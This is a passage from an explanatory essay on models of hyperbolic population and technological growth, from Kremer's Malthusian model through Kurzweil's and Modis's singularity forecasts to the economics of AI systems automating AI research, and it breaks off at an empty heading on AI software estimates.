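Von Foerster and his colleagues offered only a loose explanation of the hyperbola, based on cooperation. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer derived it from two specific assumptions: more people have more ideas, and better ideas raise the number of people the land can feed.

The second statement comes from Thomas Malthus. In the version that Sandberg sets out, total output Y depends on technology A and the population L:

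Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and reflects the fixed supply of land, which means that twice as many farmers grow less than twice as much food. Malthus held that whenever output per person rises above subsistence, the population grows until it is back at subsistence. If output per person is therefore constant, the equation ties the population to technology:

L = constant × A^((1−α)/α)

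With α = 1/2, for instance, the population is simply proportional to technology, and a doubling of A feeds twice as many people.

For the first statement, Kremer assumed that everyone has the same chance of coming up with something useful and that everyone else can then use it. Twice as many people therefore make technology grow at twice the percentage rate:

dA/dt = BLA

By the Malthusian relation, the population's percentage growth rate is (1−α)/α times that of technology, which is BL. So

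dL/dt = B((1−α)/α) × L²

This is the power law with an exponent of exactly 2, close to the 2.01 from the 1960 fit. Hyperbolic growth requires both assumptions, because technology would grow only exponentially if the population were fixed, and the population would not grow if technology were fixed.

Kremer tested the model in two ways, one of which was to compare population growth with population size, using estimates from a million years ago to 1990. He found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the population for most of that time.

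Kremer's other test compared five regions that could no longer exchange ideas after the last ice age ended and rising seas covered the land bridges between them. They were the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the mainland. If they all started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more people and should have advanced faster. By about 1500, the regions' technological ranking matched their ranking by size. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas with their cities and farming, the hunter-gatherers of mainland Australia, and the Tasmanians, who had simpler tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before.

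The result is striking, but there are only five cases, and a larger landmass has more species of plants and animals to domesticate as well as more people. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of more people from that of more land.

### Later fits to population and output

After the growth rate began to fall, several researchers went back to the long-run data, often adding economic output to population. They disagreed about both the shape of the curve and the date.

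Andrey Korotayev's models separate population from technology, as Kremer's does, but let the population take time to adjust. In the version that Sandberg gives, the population N grows towards a ceiling that is proportional to technology T:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

If the population stays close to its ceiling, N is about bT, and technology grows at a rate proportional to its own square, which again gives a hyperbola. Korotayev and his colleagues also argued that world output should follow a steeper hyperbola, proportional to 1/(T − t)², where T is now the date of the singularity, because the number of people and the surplus each produces both grow hyperbolically. Their fit to output from the year 1 to 1973 became infinite in 2005, the year before they published it. They didn't mean it as a forecast, since growth had already slowed.

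Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) fitted population, output and stock market indices with a curve that oscillates as it climbs. The waves get closer together as the singularity approaches, a pattern physicists find in materials about to break. Their curves put the singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted it as an abrupt change of regime that no ordinary innovation could delay, since innovation drives the growth. A curve with waves has more adjustable numbers than a plain hyperbola and so will fit almost any bumpy record better, which makes the close fit weaker evidence than it looks.

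Even a simple hyperbola does not determine the singularity's date precisely. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the 1960 formula, shows that a hyperbola with a different exponent and a singularity around 2100 also fits the old data reasonably well.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) estimated world output over two million years and fitted it with a sequence of exponentials, each with its own constant growth rate, instead of a hyperbola. Output doubled every 224,000 years while people hunted, every 909 years while they farmed, and every 6.3 years once they had industry. Sandberg reports that a hyperbola fitted worse. In Hanson's account, the growth rate jumps a hundredfold or more between eras, in less than one of the old doubling times. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next jump would come in this century. A jump as large as either of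 the last two would reduce the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days. But these projections extrapolate from only two jumps, and the model doesn't explain why those jumps happened.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) addresses a statistical weakness in the earlier fits, which treat each departure from the curve as a separate error with no effect on later output. Shocks do have lasting effects, because a population that loses a third of its members to plague has to grow again from the lower level. Roodman therefore added random shocks to the growth equation itself, so that each shock affects later growth, and fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BCE. The fitted model gives a range of possible singularity dates with a median of 2047.

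A model of this kind can also be checked by calculating how probable it made each new figure, given the earlier ones. Roodman reported that his did badly at two points. Output grew faster during the Industrial Revolution than the model had made likely, and since about the 1970s it has grown more slowly than the model predicts, decade after decade. If the shocks were independent, as the model assumes, they would not keep pushing growth in the same direction. Roodman recognised that something outside the model was probably holding growth back. His median of 2047 depends on this influence ending, but nothing in the model would end it.

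### Why growth slowed down

For most of history, extra output led to a larger population, as Malthus described, but this link eventually failed. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, output rose too fast for population growth to absorb, and incomes moved well above subsistence. People then chose to have fewer children, even though they were richer than their parents had been. Economists attribute this to the rising value of parents' time, schooling that made each child more expensive and more productive, and old age no longer depending on surviving sons, but they disagree about how much each mattered. As a result, a rise in output no longer produced a matching rise in population. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition.

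Falling mortality explains why the break followed the fastest growth ever recorded. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told Tiroler Tageszeitung that population growth accelerated in recent centuries mainly because fewer people died, above all fewer children. This could happen only once, because when nearly all children survive, medicine can't add much more to population growth, and further growth depends mostly on the birth rate. Ediev said that in surveys almost everywhere, people now want about two children, a preference that in effect limits population as the "peoplo-stat" was meant to.

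The Week recounts a different objection from early critics, that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This minimum generation time, of the kind discussed in the previous section, does rule out the infinity. But the formula's doubling time fell below nine months only in 2025, so the limit wouldn't have affected the forecast for its first 65 years. A limit on the number of children a woman can bear, which Ediev also mentions, takes effect sooner. Few countries have ever grown by more than about 4% a year through births alone, and the formula passed that rate in 2002. People's choices had slowed population growth decades earlier, when it was still far below what biology allows.

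Modellers have since added the missing feedback. Korotayev and his colleagues multiplied population growth by the share of people who can't read, using literacy as a stand-in for education and the changes that accompany it. When 5% of people can read, the growth rate is 95% of what it would otherwise be, and it falls towards zero as literacy becomes universal. Sergei Kapitza, whose model Sandberg describes, kept the rule that growth depends on the square of the population but capped how fast people can reproduce. In his model, population growth speeds up until around 2000 and then slows, with no singularity.

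The literacy version shows why nobody could have found the feedback that was about to end the hyperbola in the 24 numbers of the 1960 data, even with a perfect statistical method. The factor stays between 0.95 and 1 for nearly two thousand years, so it changes the curve by less than the 7% by which the estimates already missed it. Someone could have suspected the feedback from other evidence, though, because birth rates in parts of Europe had been falling since the nineteenth century.

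### Are the old numbers good enough?

The two-thousand-year hyperbola may never have existed. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that most population figures for the time before about 1500 are little better than guesses. They can't show whether growth accelerated steadily or stayed slow and exponential until one large jump at the Industrial Revolution.

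Published estimates of world population range from about 170 to 330 million for the year 1 and from about 250 to 350 million for the year 1000. The population could therefore have doubled in that millennium or shrunk by a quarter. A claim that growth was speeding up is even more uncertain, because it compares one such change with the next.

Kremer's first test relies on figures like these. The choice between a hyperbola and a sequence of exponentials also affects forecasts. If growth is hyperbolic, acceleration is normal and the last sixty years are an exception that needs an explanation. A constant growth rate is normal under Hanson's or Garfinkel's steps, so another acceleration would need a new cause on the scale of farming or industry.

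Defenders of the hyperbola reply that their case does not depend on the ancient estimates. Population growth clearly rose between 1500 and 1960, when the records are much better, and it seems to have risen over several centuries instead of in one jump. The mechanism also has independent support, since it is hard to deny that more people have more ideas or that sharing an idea does not use it up. Ediev never thought the formula could work as a forecast, but says that its close historical fit may reflect a real feedback between population and knowledge.

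Yakovenko's recent reanalysis, *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, partly supports both sides. He fitted population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that the population at first grew exponentially, multiplying by about 2.7 every three thousand years. Growth then gradually became faster than exponential, but the population followed a hyperbola, with a singularity in 2030, only from about 1700. Ediev likewise finds the 1960 formula extraordinarily accurate from about 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century.

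On this evidence the acceleration was real, but the hyperbola lasted about 260 years instead of two thousand. The population grew less than fivefold in that time, and little more than two doublings is too few to determine an exponent, because other faster-than-exponential curves would fit nearly as well. Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient figures seem justified, but his picture of a single jump is harder to reconcile with the gradual acceleration that Yakovenko finds before 1700.

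### If machines take the place of people

Li and colleagues remark that hyperbolic growth is back as a hypothesis about software. The population loop failed because it needed parents to turn extra output into extra children, and they stopped doing so. That reason doesn't apply to computers, because a company that earns more from its computers can buy more of them, and it doesn't start to want fewer as it gets richer. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this argument about AI in his 2019 post *1960*, where he says that the slowdown in births cancelled the singularity and that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers.

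Sandberg describes an extension of Kremer's model that can produce a finite-time singularity even with a constant population. In this version, research uses equipment as well as people, and part of output goes into making more equipment. Doubling the research equipment multiplies the pace of discovery by 2^β, and doubling existing technology multiplies it by 2^θ. The singularity occurs if β + θ is greater than 1. Testing whether real research meets that condition requires evidence other than population history.

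Some of the lesson carries over to machines. Whatever slowed population growth was not visible in the data until it had already taken effect, and a feedback loop made of machines may also have limits that nobody has modelled. The economist Javier Birchenall makes this point in comments reported by Tiroler Tageszeitung. He thinks von Foerster's mathematics was sound but that von Foerster mistook a temporary pattern for a universal law. He gives the same warning about AI, where current rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

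He also applies it to today's worries about depopulation. If the world's population kept shrinking at Japan's rate of natural decrease, 0.77% a year, he says the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. The date is hard to reproduce, since a steady decline at that rate would still leave about two million people alive then, but he offers it only to show that such dates mean little.

Kremer's model also assumes that technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. This assumption has not done well since 1960 either, and its failure matters more for AI. The population is now 2.8 times as large as it was then, so technology should be improving 2.8 times as fast in percentage terms, or faster still if only professional researchers count, since their numbers have grown much more than the population. Productivity statistics show no such acceleration, and in the rich countries productivity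 has grown more slowly since the 1970s than in the decades before. Falling birth rates can't explain this, because the population grew anyway. Either the statistics miss a great deal of progress, or each new idea now takes more people to find. If ideas have become harder to find, replacing people with machines would repair the link from output to population that broke in the 1960s, but it would not strengthen the link from population to technology.

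## Milestones and computing trends: exponential or S-curve?

World population measures technology indirectly at best. Kurzweil tried to measure technological progress directly, using how quickly major innovations follow one another and how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. He thought both records showed an acceleration that would continue, and he used the computing record to date the singularity to 2045. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had collected much of the data on innovations, concluded from the same data that change was about to slow down.

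### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that evolution, of both species and machines, uses the methods of each stage to create the next. Better methods bring the next stage sooner, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. Engineers, for example, use existing computers to design better ones. Success also attracts money, which raises the growth rate itself. Any single method, or "paradigm" in his terms, follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving. Kurzweil claims that a new paradigm then takes over and the overall trend continues.

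Kurzweil estimated that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expressed this in years of progress at the pace of 2000. The twentieth century contained about 20 such years, and the twenty-first would contain about 20,000. An exact doubling every ten years gives about 14,800, but he thought the doublings would also speed up. Starting in 2000, the first 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years, and the next 20 would take 7.

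In *Appendix L*, an online essay on Kurzweil, Michael Bess continued this series by halving each interval. After fifteen rounds, less than thirty years on, a twentieth century's worth of change would take about eight hours, which he considered absurd. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil states, the intervals shrink more slowly. Successive portions of 20 years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth still takes eleven months. The sum of these intervals grows without limit, so Bess's objection applies to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, which Kurzweil's stated rate does not imply.

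Kurzweil's evidence for the long acceleration was a chart of milestones in the history of life and technology. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, and the points lie close to a straight diagonal line. To show that he hadn't picked events to suit his argument, he drew a second chart from fifteen published or expert lists, and it looked much the same.

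On such a diagonal, the time from one milestone to the next is a fixed fraction of the earlier one's age. If the fraction is a half, a milestone 1,000 years ago is followed by ones 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and infinitely many fit before the present. The line therefore describes a hyperbola with its singularity at the date from which the list's compiler counts backwards. That is a strange result for a law of nature, but it has a simple explanation in how people compile such lists.

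### From the price of computing to 2045

The other record shows how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, on 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Exponential growth would be a straight line on Kurzweil's logarithmic chart, but the points curve upwards. Computing per dollar doubled every three years before 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

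To explain this, he assumed that computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that computers add to this knowledge in proportion to their power. That gives exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the result is doubly exponential, and he fitted the data with

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

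This gives about 2.5 billion in 2000 and 10¹⁶ in 2023. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite but become so high that the change would look like a rupture to people who had not enhanced their intelligence.

Ray Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In 2001 he predicted that $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations per second, according to Nvidia. Per dollar, that is roughly 400 times less than he predicted, or 50 times less using the less precise 8-bit arithmetic common in AI systems. At one doubling a year, the forecast was six to nine years too early. This is a modest error for a forecast made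 two decades ahead, but it suggests that the doubling time did not keep shrinking.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the steps from this curve to 2045:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, about the capacity of all living human brains.
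3. That will not yet be enough to transform human life profoundly.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
5. That will be enough, so the singularity comes in about 2045.

The weakest step in the argument is the choice of a factor of a billion. AI Impacts finds it unclear why producing as much computing power each year as all human brains combined would not cause a profound disruption in the 2030s, if producing a billion times as much would do so in the 2040s. The argument also compares yearly production of computers with the total stock of brains, though this makes little difference if machines last only a few years.

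The move from step 1 to step 4 also requires a billionfold increase in computing per dollar, or about thirty doublings, in thirteen to fifteen years. That is a doubling every five or six months. At a steady doubling every year, step 4 would come in the early 2060s.

Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone is not enough. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. AI Impacts points out that he never worked out whether this progress would produce the software by the time the hardware was ready. He later cited the mathematician Martin Grötschel's example of a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The example shows that software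 can improve faster than hardware, but one well-defined problem is weak evidence about software for general intelligence.

In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps his two main dates, predicting human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by then people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

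### Modis's milestones

Modis started with 20 milestones that he and some colleagues had brainstormed. Critics said the choice might be biased, so he looked for other people's lists. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, used twelve of these lists and one of his own. The sources included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the biochemist Paul Boyer, whose milestones came without dates, so Modis supplied them. Together the lists contained 302 dates, which he grouped into 28 clusters running from the Big Bang to the Internet.

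He then needed a measure of how much each milestone changed the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all major milestones are equally important, the change is a constant divided by that time:

change = importance / years to the next milestone

In Modis's list, the Industrial Revolution (1777) came 123 years before modern physics (1900). Nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor followed 50 years later, and the Internet and the human genome 45 years after that. Modis calculates each milestone's "complexity" as one divided by the number of years until the next, so the Industrial Revolution scores 1/123, modern physics 1/50 and the 1950 cluster 1/45. These scores contain no information beyond the gaps between dates.

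He fitted two curves to the scores, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. In the exponential fit, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so each gap is 47% as long as the last. Because the gaps shrink by a constant factor, they add up to a finite time, and change becomes infinite at a finite date. The fit predicted a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year.

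In the logistic fit, the total amount of change follows an S-curve, so the change per milestone rises to a peak and then falls. Modis found the peak in the 1990s. After that, the gaps between milestones should lengthen to 38, 45 and 69 years.

Modis gave the logistic fit a confidence level of 70% and the exponential 30%. Each figure is how often random errors alone would produce a worse fit if that curve were true, not the probability that the curve is right. Neither is low enough to reject its curve. A direct comparison favours the logistic more strongly, but only if the error estimates are right, and those for the most recent milestones are arbitrary. Sagan's list, the only outside one that reached the twentieth century, was too coarse to help, so Modis used his own dates and assigned them the average error of the older milestones.

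Ten years later, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) called the quality of the fit a weak argument and relied more on what each curve predicted. He had thought it absurd that all future change could arrive within a generation, as the exponential implied. But the logistic also led him to an odd conclusion, that the universe was about halfway through its life, because the curve is symmetrical and starts at the Big Bang.

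He also applied his method to 13 events chosen by Richard Coren and found a peak around 1860. He took this as some corroboration but admitted that the agreement with his own date was partly luck. In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, David LePoire notes that Modis's series can be read either as the first half of an S-curve or as a run-up to a singularity.

### How the forecasts turned out

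The table gives the dates from Modis's 2012 chapter. His 2002 paper gave 2038 as the first logistic date, apparently because he counted the 38-year gap from 2000 instead of 1995.

| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential fit | Logistic fit | Modis's later account |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 | AI, dated 2023 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | expected around 2050 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 | – |

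In an update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) wrote that an exponential trend would have brought milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared. The next milestone on the logistic curve, around 2033, might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He took this to confirm that there was no need for a singularity.

This is a poor test because the forecaster also decides what counts as a milestone. Someone else might have chosen the smartphone (2007), CRISPR gene editing (2012) and the transformer (2017), the network design behind current language models, and concluded that the exponential fit well. Modis had also said that his singularity date could easily be wrong by more than 20 years, so a missing milestone in 2008 is weak evidence. The exponential does fail eventually, because it predicts a milestone as important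 as the Internet or the Industrial Revolution for every week of 2022, and nobody could list that many.

The logistic has since had problems too. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, and *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dates it to 2023. That is ten years before the logistic forecast and fourteen after the exponential one. The direction of the logistic's error matters more than its size. The logistic had change peaking in the 1990s and the next gap lasting 38 years, but AI came only 28 years after the Internet. This was shorter than the 45-year gap that preceded the Internet, so by Modis's own measure, change had accelerated again.

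His new curve uses only human milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. It moves the peak from the 1990s to about the arrival of AI and puts the next milestone around 2050 instead of 2078. He still expects a slowdown, but both curves place the peak close to the time he drew them.

### Other attempts to measure the pace of change

The physicist Alexander Panov (2005) drew up a separate series of about twenty turning points, from the origin of life to the information revolution. On average, each interval was about 37% as long as the one before, which put the singularity at 2004, give or take fifteen years.

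Korotayev, whose population models appeared in the previous section, reanalysed both series in 2018 by fitting a hyperbola directly to the number of milestones per year. The fits were extremely close. In each case the rate was roughly two divided by the number of years left before a singularity, which fell in 2029 for Modis's series and in 2027 for Panov's. But by the end of 2026, even the curve for Modis's series implies about one milestone a year as important as farming or the printing press.

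Korotayev read the singularity as a turning point after which the pace would slow. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, likewise expects the trend to break, as the hyperbolic growth of population did in the 1960s. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, also finds that the development of the universe slowed for a few billion years after the Big Bang. If so, Modis was wrong to assume that a single law of growth had applied since the beginning.

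Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas (2011) studied profound social changes over shorter periods, some driven by technology and others by people. Modis cites their work to support an eventual decline in complexity. A shorter record has better dates, but it covers too little time to test a law that is supposed to hold for billions of years.

Jonathan Huebner (2005) counted thousands of events from a chronology of science and technology, divided the number in each period by the world's population, and found that innovation per person had peaked in 1873. He also found that US patents had peaked in 1915 relative to the US population. An S-curve fitted his data better than an exponential, and he estimated that technology had already reached 85% of its limit.

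Much of the decline comes from dividing by population. The world had more than four times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so the rate per person would have fallen by nearly four fifths even if the number of innovations per year had stayed constant. Huebner's result suggests that each innovation now takes more people. It is weaker evidence that innovation is about to end. Patents per person in the United States have also risen past their 1915 level since he wrote, although changes in patent law make the counts hard to compare.

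### Do people just remember recent events better?

Modis ended his 2012 chapter by suggesting that there may be no acceleration at all. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on his list of milestones because it was as important as the Internet. He doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed, or that anyone would know what Facebook was in a thousand years. People know more about recent events, and if their knowledge fades steadily with time, that alone could explain why milestones cluster near the present.

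Suppose that one important event happens every year throughout history, so that nothing accelerates, and that an event's chance of appearing on a list is ten divided by its age in years. The list will then have about 23 events from each of three periods: 10 to 100 years ago, 100 to 1,000 years ago, and 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. On Kurzweil's chart these events would lie along the same diagonal line, with a singularity at the date the list was made, so someone compiling the list in 1500 would have found a singularity around 1500.

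The data show signs of this. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, and Modis noticed that he seemed to be filling each month, and later each second, with an event. The lists are also vague about dates. Modern humans appear 15,000 years ago in the museum's list, as Modis dated it, and 100,000 years ago in Britannica's. The agreement between lists doesn't help much, because their compilers read the same kinds of textbooks and remember the recent past better for the same reasons.

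Still, the acceleration is unlikely to be entirely an illusion. Stone hand axes kept much the same design for more than a million years, and archaeologists would have noticed if tools had changed as often then as in the last few centuries. Population growth, which can be measured without choosing milestones, also sped up between 1500 and 1960. But the choice of milestones affects the exact shape of the curve and the date of its singularity, so the lists are poor evidence for either.

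### Why early data can't show the ceiling

The price of computing doesn't have this problem, because it is a measurement. Extrapolating it is difficult for another reason. The logistic curve follows the equation

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

where X is the growing quantity, a is its early growth rate and M is the ceiling. While X is far below M, the term in brackets is almost exactly 1, and the equation is practically that of an exponential. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* uses this to explain why the early part of the curve says so little about its maximum or its turning point. The data determine a, but M has almost no effect on them.

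The table compares two logistic curves that both start at 1 and grow at about 10% a year. One has a hundred times the ceiling of the other.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 19.7 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| 40 | 52 | 55 | 55 |
| 60 | 288 | 402 | 403 |
| 100 | 957 | 18,100 | 22,000 |
| 150 | 1,000 | 97,000 | 3.3 million |

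After thirty years, both quantities have grown about twentyfold and differ by less than 2%. In year 40, measurements with a 5% error would still hardly distinguish them.

Alain Debecker and Modis (1994) studied this uncertainty by generating many S-curves with random errors and fitting each one. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling was usually within 20% of the true one. The errors grew quickly when the data covered less of the curve. Standard methods also tend to put the ceiling too low, even when the data cover the first 30% of the curve.

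Modis's own fits to world population, for example, give very different ceilings. His S-curve for the population since the year 1 levels off at 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, with an estimated uncertainty of up to 75% either way. His fit to recent decades levels off at about 9 billion, which is nearly 200 times lower and far outside that error range. The range covers random errors in the data, but not errors from choosing the wrong period or the wrong kind of curve.

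Modis nevertheless claimed to know roughly how much growth remains in any trend that looks exponential. Kurzweil had written that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable. Modis replied in *There Will Be No Singularity* that an S-curve at 13% of its ceiling is already clearly different from an exponential. He argued that a process below 10% of its ceiling is like a seedling that a rabbit can eat, too small to affect society seriously. He concluded that a trend that still looks exponential but already matters must be at 10 to 13% of its ceiling, with room to grow seven- to tenfold.

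The seedling argument assumes what it needs to prove. A technology's effect on society depends on its actual size, which can be large even if it is a tiny fraction of some distant ceiling. Modis applied his rule to the number of transistors on a chip and expected less than an eightfold increase from about the 2012 level. Intel's Poulson processor of that year, which he used as evidence of a slowdown, had 3.1 billion transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell, announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. That is 67 times as many, close to the 64 times that doubling every two years would have produced. Blackwell is a larger and much more expensive chip of a different kind, but transistor counts have passed the ceiling Modis expected.

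His forecast for the Internet was also too low. He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33%, at least for a while. By 2024, about two thirds of the world's population was online.

### Can new S-curves keep the growth going?

In a reply printed with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil complained that Modis had attacked a claim Kurzweil never made. He pointed out that his book says repeatedly that each paradigm follows an S-curve. Modis's examples of saturation, such as car accidents and AIDS deaths, weren't information technologies, he argued, and transistors per chip belonged to only one paradigm. He held that the right measure was calculations per second per constant dollar, which had grown through five paradigms without slowing down.

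A chain of S-curves can produce an exponential. Suppose each new technology raises performance tenfold before it levels off, and a successor arrives every twenty years. Performance then doubles every six years on average for as long as successors keep coming. If each successor takes half as long as the last, the chain reaches a singularity. If each raises performance by a smaller percentage than the last, the chain may level off. Which of these happens depends on the size and timing of gains from technologies that nobody has invented yet.

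Modis had two answers. One was that growth pauses between S-curves, because a new technology takes time to get going after the old one levels off. These lulls should last about as long as the periods of fast growth. The other was that the small S-curves add up to a large one, which also levels off. He cited the chemical elements, which were discovered in four waves over three centuries, and Italy's railways, which were built in three waves. LePoire describes a similar pattern in fundamental physics, where each topic grew along its own S-curve and the series of topics as a whole also follows one. Topics grew slowly in the time of Galileo and Newton and fastest in the early to mid-twentieth century.

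According to Modis, the small S-curves within a large one last longest in the middle and get shorter towards its end. Products that replace each other faster and faster would then be a sign of exhaustion, where Kurzweil would see acceleration. Modis tested the idea on Microsoft Windows. XP had lasted longest before its successor came out, and Vista and Windows 7 each lasted just over half as long, so he concluded that the technology would be 69 to 80% exhausted by 2012. But Windows 10, released in 2015, went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP. The rule does not seem reliable enough to show how much of a technology's potential remains.

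The record of computing before 2000 favours Kurzweil, since none of the four paradigm changes caused a lull long enough to stand out in his price data. Since 2000, computing per dollar has continued to grow exponentially but has fallen behind his doubly exponential formula. He predicted that the next paradigm would be three-dimensional computing, perhaps with carbon nanotubes. In 2012 he could point to chips stacked in layers for memory and image sensors, but these extend the silicon chip and don't yet replace it.

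Even if new computing technologies keep replacing old ones, physics limits how far computing can improve. In 2012, Kurzweil concluded from the matter and energy needed to process a bit of information that computing per dollar could still improve by a factor of trillions. A trillionfold increase is only forty doublings, which would take until about 2052 at one doubling a year. Under his own doubly exponential formula, it would take until about 2046. He had said in 2001 that physical limits wouldn't matter before the end of the century, but on these figures computing would reach them at about the same time as his singularity.

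The limit is closer for the type of computer in use today. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The RTX 4090 uses about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules for each arithmetic operation, about two billion times as much, and each operation erases many bits. Computers could therefore become at most about two billion times as energy-efficient unless engineers cool them far below room temperature or build reversible computers, which avoid erasing information. Better manufacturing could still make the machines cheaper, but it would not reduce the energy they need.

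Vinge, who also replied to Modis, thought the critical question was how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. The singularity as he defined it could still happen if progress follows an S-curve, as long as the curve levels off above that point. Neither the milestones nor the price of computing can show where that point is.

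## AI that does AI research: when progress would speed itself up

Today, Good's argument is applied to AI companies, where AI systems already write most of the code and might one day do all of the research. Chan and colleagues focus on research that improves software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind an AI system. A company can use better software in the next round of research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion would be a large acceleration caused by software progress alone, with the stock of chips fixed. It would require the workforce of AI researchers to grow fast enough to make up for the shrinking supply of easy ideas.

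### The idea production function

Economists describe this contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Let A be the quality of AI software, for instance how much work it does per unit of computing, and let E be the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant that only sets the pace,

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^l

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

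growth rate of A = E^l / A^b

The exponent l measures how much research speeds up when more people work on it at once. With l = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume that l is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With l = 0.5, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 41%.

The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a given workforce can achieve by a factor of 2^b. If b = 1, the growth rate halves with each doubling, so a workforce of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year and A's percentage growth rate falls.

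Keeping the growth rate steady therefore takes a growing workforce. E^l has to rise as fast as A^b, so each doubling of E yields l/b doublings of A. The ratio l/b is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as good, and if r is 0.5, it makes software only 41% better.

Up to this point the workforce comes from outside the equation. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the first equation gives

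dA/dt = k^l × A^(1+l−b)

This is the power law dA/dt = kA^p again, with p = 1 + l − b. Growth accelerates towards a finite-time singularity if p is above 1, which happens exactly when l is greater than b, or equivalently when r is greater than 1. With l = 1 and b = 0.5, r is 2 and A follows the hyperbolic curve with p = 1.5 from the earlier examples. Swapping the two exponents gives an r of 0.5, and A's percentage growth rate keeps falling even though AI does all the research.

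### How much harder do ideas get?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth rates of several fields with the research effort behind them. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Across the US economy, research effort had to double every 13 years to keep productivity growth steady.

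These figures can support either side of the debate over an intelligence explosion, though they are often quoted as evidence against one. Chips went through about 21 doublings while research effort doubled just over four times, so r was about 5. For the whole economy, the paper's estimates imply an r of about 0.3. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but full automation would make progress accelerate in a field with an r like that of chips and not in one with an r like the whole economy's.

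The estimate of r for chips is somewhat too high for a software intelligence explosion, in which only the labour would grow. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, and Chan and colleagues point out that spending pays for equipment as well as people.

### Estimates for AI software

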